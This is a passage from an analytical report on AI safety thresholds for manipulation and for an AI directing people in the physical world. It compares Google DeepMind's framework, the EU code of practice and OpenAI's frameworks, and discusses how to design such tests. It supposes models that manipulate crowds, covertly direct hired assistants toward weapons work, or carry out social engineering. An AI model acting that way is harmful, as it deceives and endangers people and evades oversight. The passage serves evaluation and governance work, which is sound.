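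The EU code sets a similar standard. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires developers to match the elicitation that likely misusers could achieve and the tools that developers expect ordinary users to have. A direction test that gave the AI only still photos would not meet this requirement if smart glasses with live video were already on sale. The code also suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

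A test that finds no effect also needs enough participants to rule out effects that would matter. If 10% of followers succeed both with the AI and without it, and each arm has 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 13 percentage points either side of zero, so the AI might still more than double the success rate. With 400 people per arm, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either side. Stating the largest effect the test could have missed is therefore more useful than reporting only that it found no effect.

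Null results also become outdated as newer models come out. To account for this, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, so that it gets a warning before a model can reach a danger level between full assessments. To track models' ability to direct people, researchers could keep a small set of buildings, rerun a cheap version of the test with each major model, and save the large trial for when the score rises sharply.

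### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Developers and regulators have begun to define when a model's influence over people becomes dangerous. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a Critical Capability Level, its term for an ability that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means relative to a world without generative AI, so the implied comparison is closer to the neutral note than to a human persuader.

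The 2026 wording of the level differs little from the definition in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind still labels the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, reasoning that such harm would develop relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. The April revision added a lower tier of warning levels for significant but less than severe harm, which covers weapons, AI research and misalignment but not manipulation.

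Google DeepMind told Axios that its manipulation tests include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes between efficacy (whether manipulation changes what people think or do) and propensity (how often a model attempts it). This distinction is also useful for tests of direction, because a model that could talk people into risky errands might rarely try. But the framework doesn't state how large a change in behaviour counts as substantial. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism seems fair on manipulation, because two reviewers could disagree about whether a 20-point rise in compliance meant the model had reached the level set in the framework.

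### The EU's code of practice

The EU code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess. It defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make especially important decisions. It includes the risk on the grounds that such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

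The code sets no numerical threshold. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, but for manipulation these must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can already do. Developers must also report how their models' scores compare with human baselines, where applicable. A gap-closing score or a measure of extra compliance would fit these rules.

EPD (2025), a European organisation that supports democracy, argued that the code's language on manipulation "remains abstract and lacks actionable clarity". It wanted the code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The effect of such calls would be easier to measure than a distorted belief, because staying at home on election day is observable behaviour. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the European Commission's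 taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review around mid-2027.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The threshold that came closest to measuring what people do was in an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The highest level required a model to be persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests, so a change of opinion alone would not have counted.

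OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework on 15 April 2025. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed to meet, but it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

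In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk. That objection is reasonable, since society also has to prepare for pandemics and OpenAI still tests whether its models could help start one. OpenAI's case is stronger on severity, because no experiment has come close to showing that a persuasive model could cause thousands of deaths. But if OpenAI doesn't track the ability to persuade, that ability could grow for some time before OpenAI notices that it has become that dangerous.

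OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage rules, investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 revision made human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions, one of five core values. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the new version. A rule about how a model should behave also doesn't measure what the model could do without the rule.

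OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does include manipulation, and it sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no capability tiers for it, but gives three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It prefers to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand. The lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with the EU code's requirement for measurable ones, though the document is a public summary and the full version may contain more.

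The Preparedness Framework may change again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it after its models approached or crossed some of the old thresholds. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned cyberattacks and control of its models, so there is no particular sign that persuasion will return to the framework.

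### Whether any threshold covers physical direction

None of these documents sets a threshold for directing people in the physical world. The definitions of manipulation mention behaviour, so they could apply to a model that tricked crowds into leaving a building. They fit less well when an AI openly pays a few people to run errands, because the AI may not need to distort anyone's beliefs.

The weapons thresholds cover one area of instruction for willing people. OpenAI's High level for biology applies to a model that, compared with the tools available in 2021, gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, including help with laboratory work. A model that watched a novice's hands and corrected their movements could reach it. The next level, Critical, includes a model that can complete the whole process through connected equipment "without human intervention". An AI that directed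 hired assistants who didn't know what they were making wouldn't fit neatly into either level, because the assistants aren't novices pursuing a weapon and the process does involve people. OpenAI would presumably treat such a model as dangerous anyway.

OpenAI comes closer with its Long-range Autonomy category, which covers models that can carry out a severe attack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or help. Long-range Autonomy is only a research category and has no capability threshold of its own.

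Some safeguards may limit a model's ability to direct people even if their descriptions don't mention it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models in sandboxes, isolated computer systems with no live internet access. A model in a sandbox can't hire a stranger, but OpenAI's employees also use new models for practical work before release and could follow a model's instructions.

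The EU code leaves the most room for a new threshold because developers must look for risks beyond the four it specifies. Its list of dangerous abilities includes controlling physical systems, but this probably refers to machines. A developer could therefore add a tier for directing people. For example, a model might reach it by closing half the gap to human directors on an hour-long job, with strangers in unfamiliar buildings and no rescues. Half is an arbitrary figure, and a developer might choose a lower one for a model that can direct thousands of people at once.
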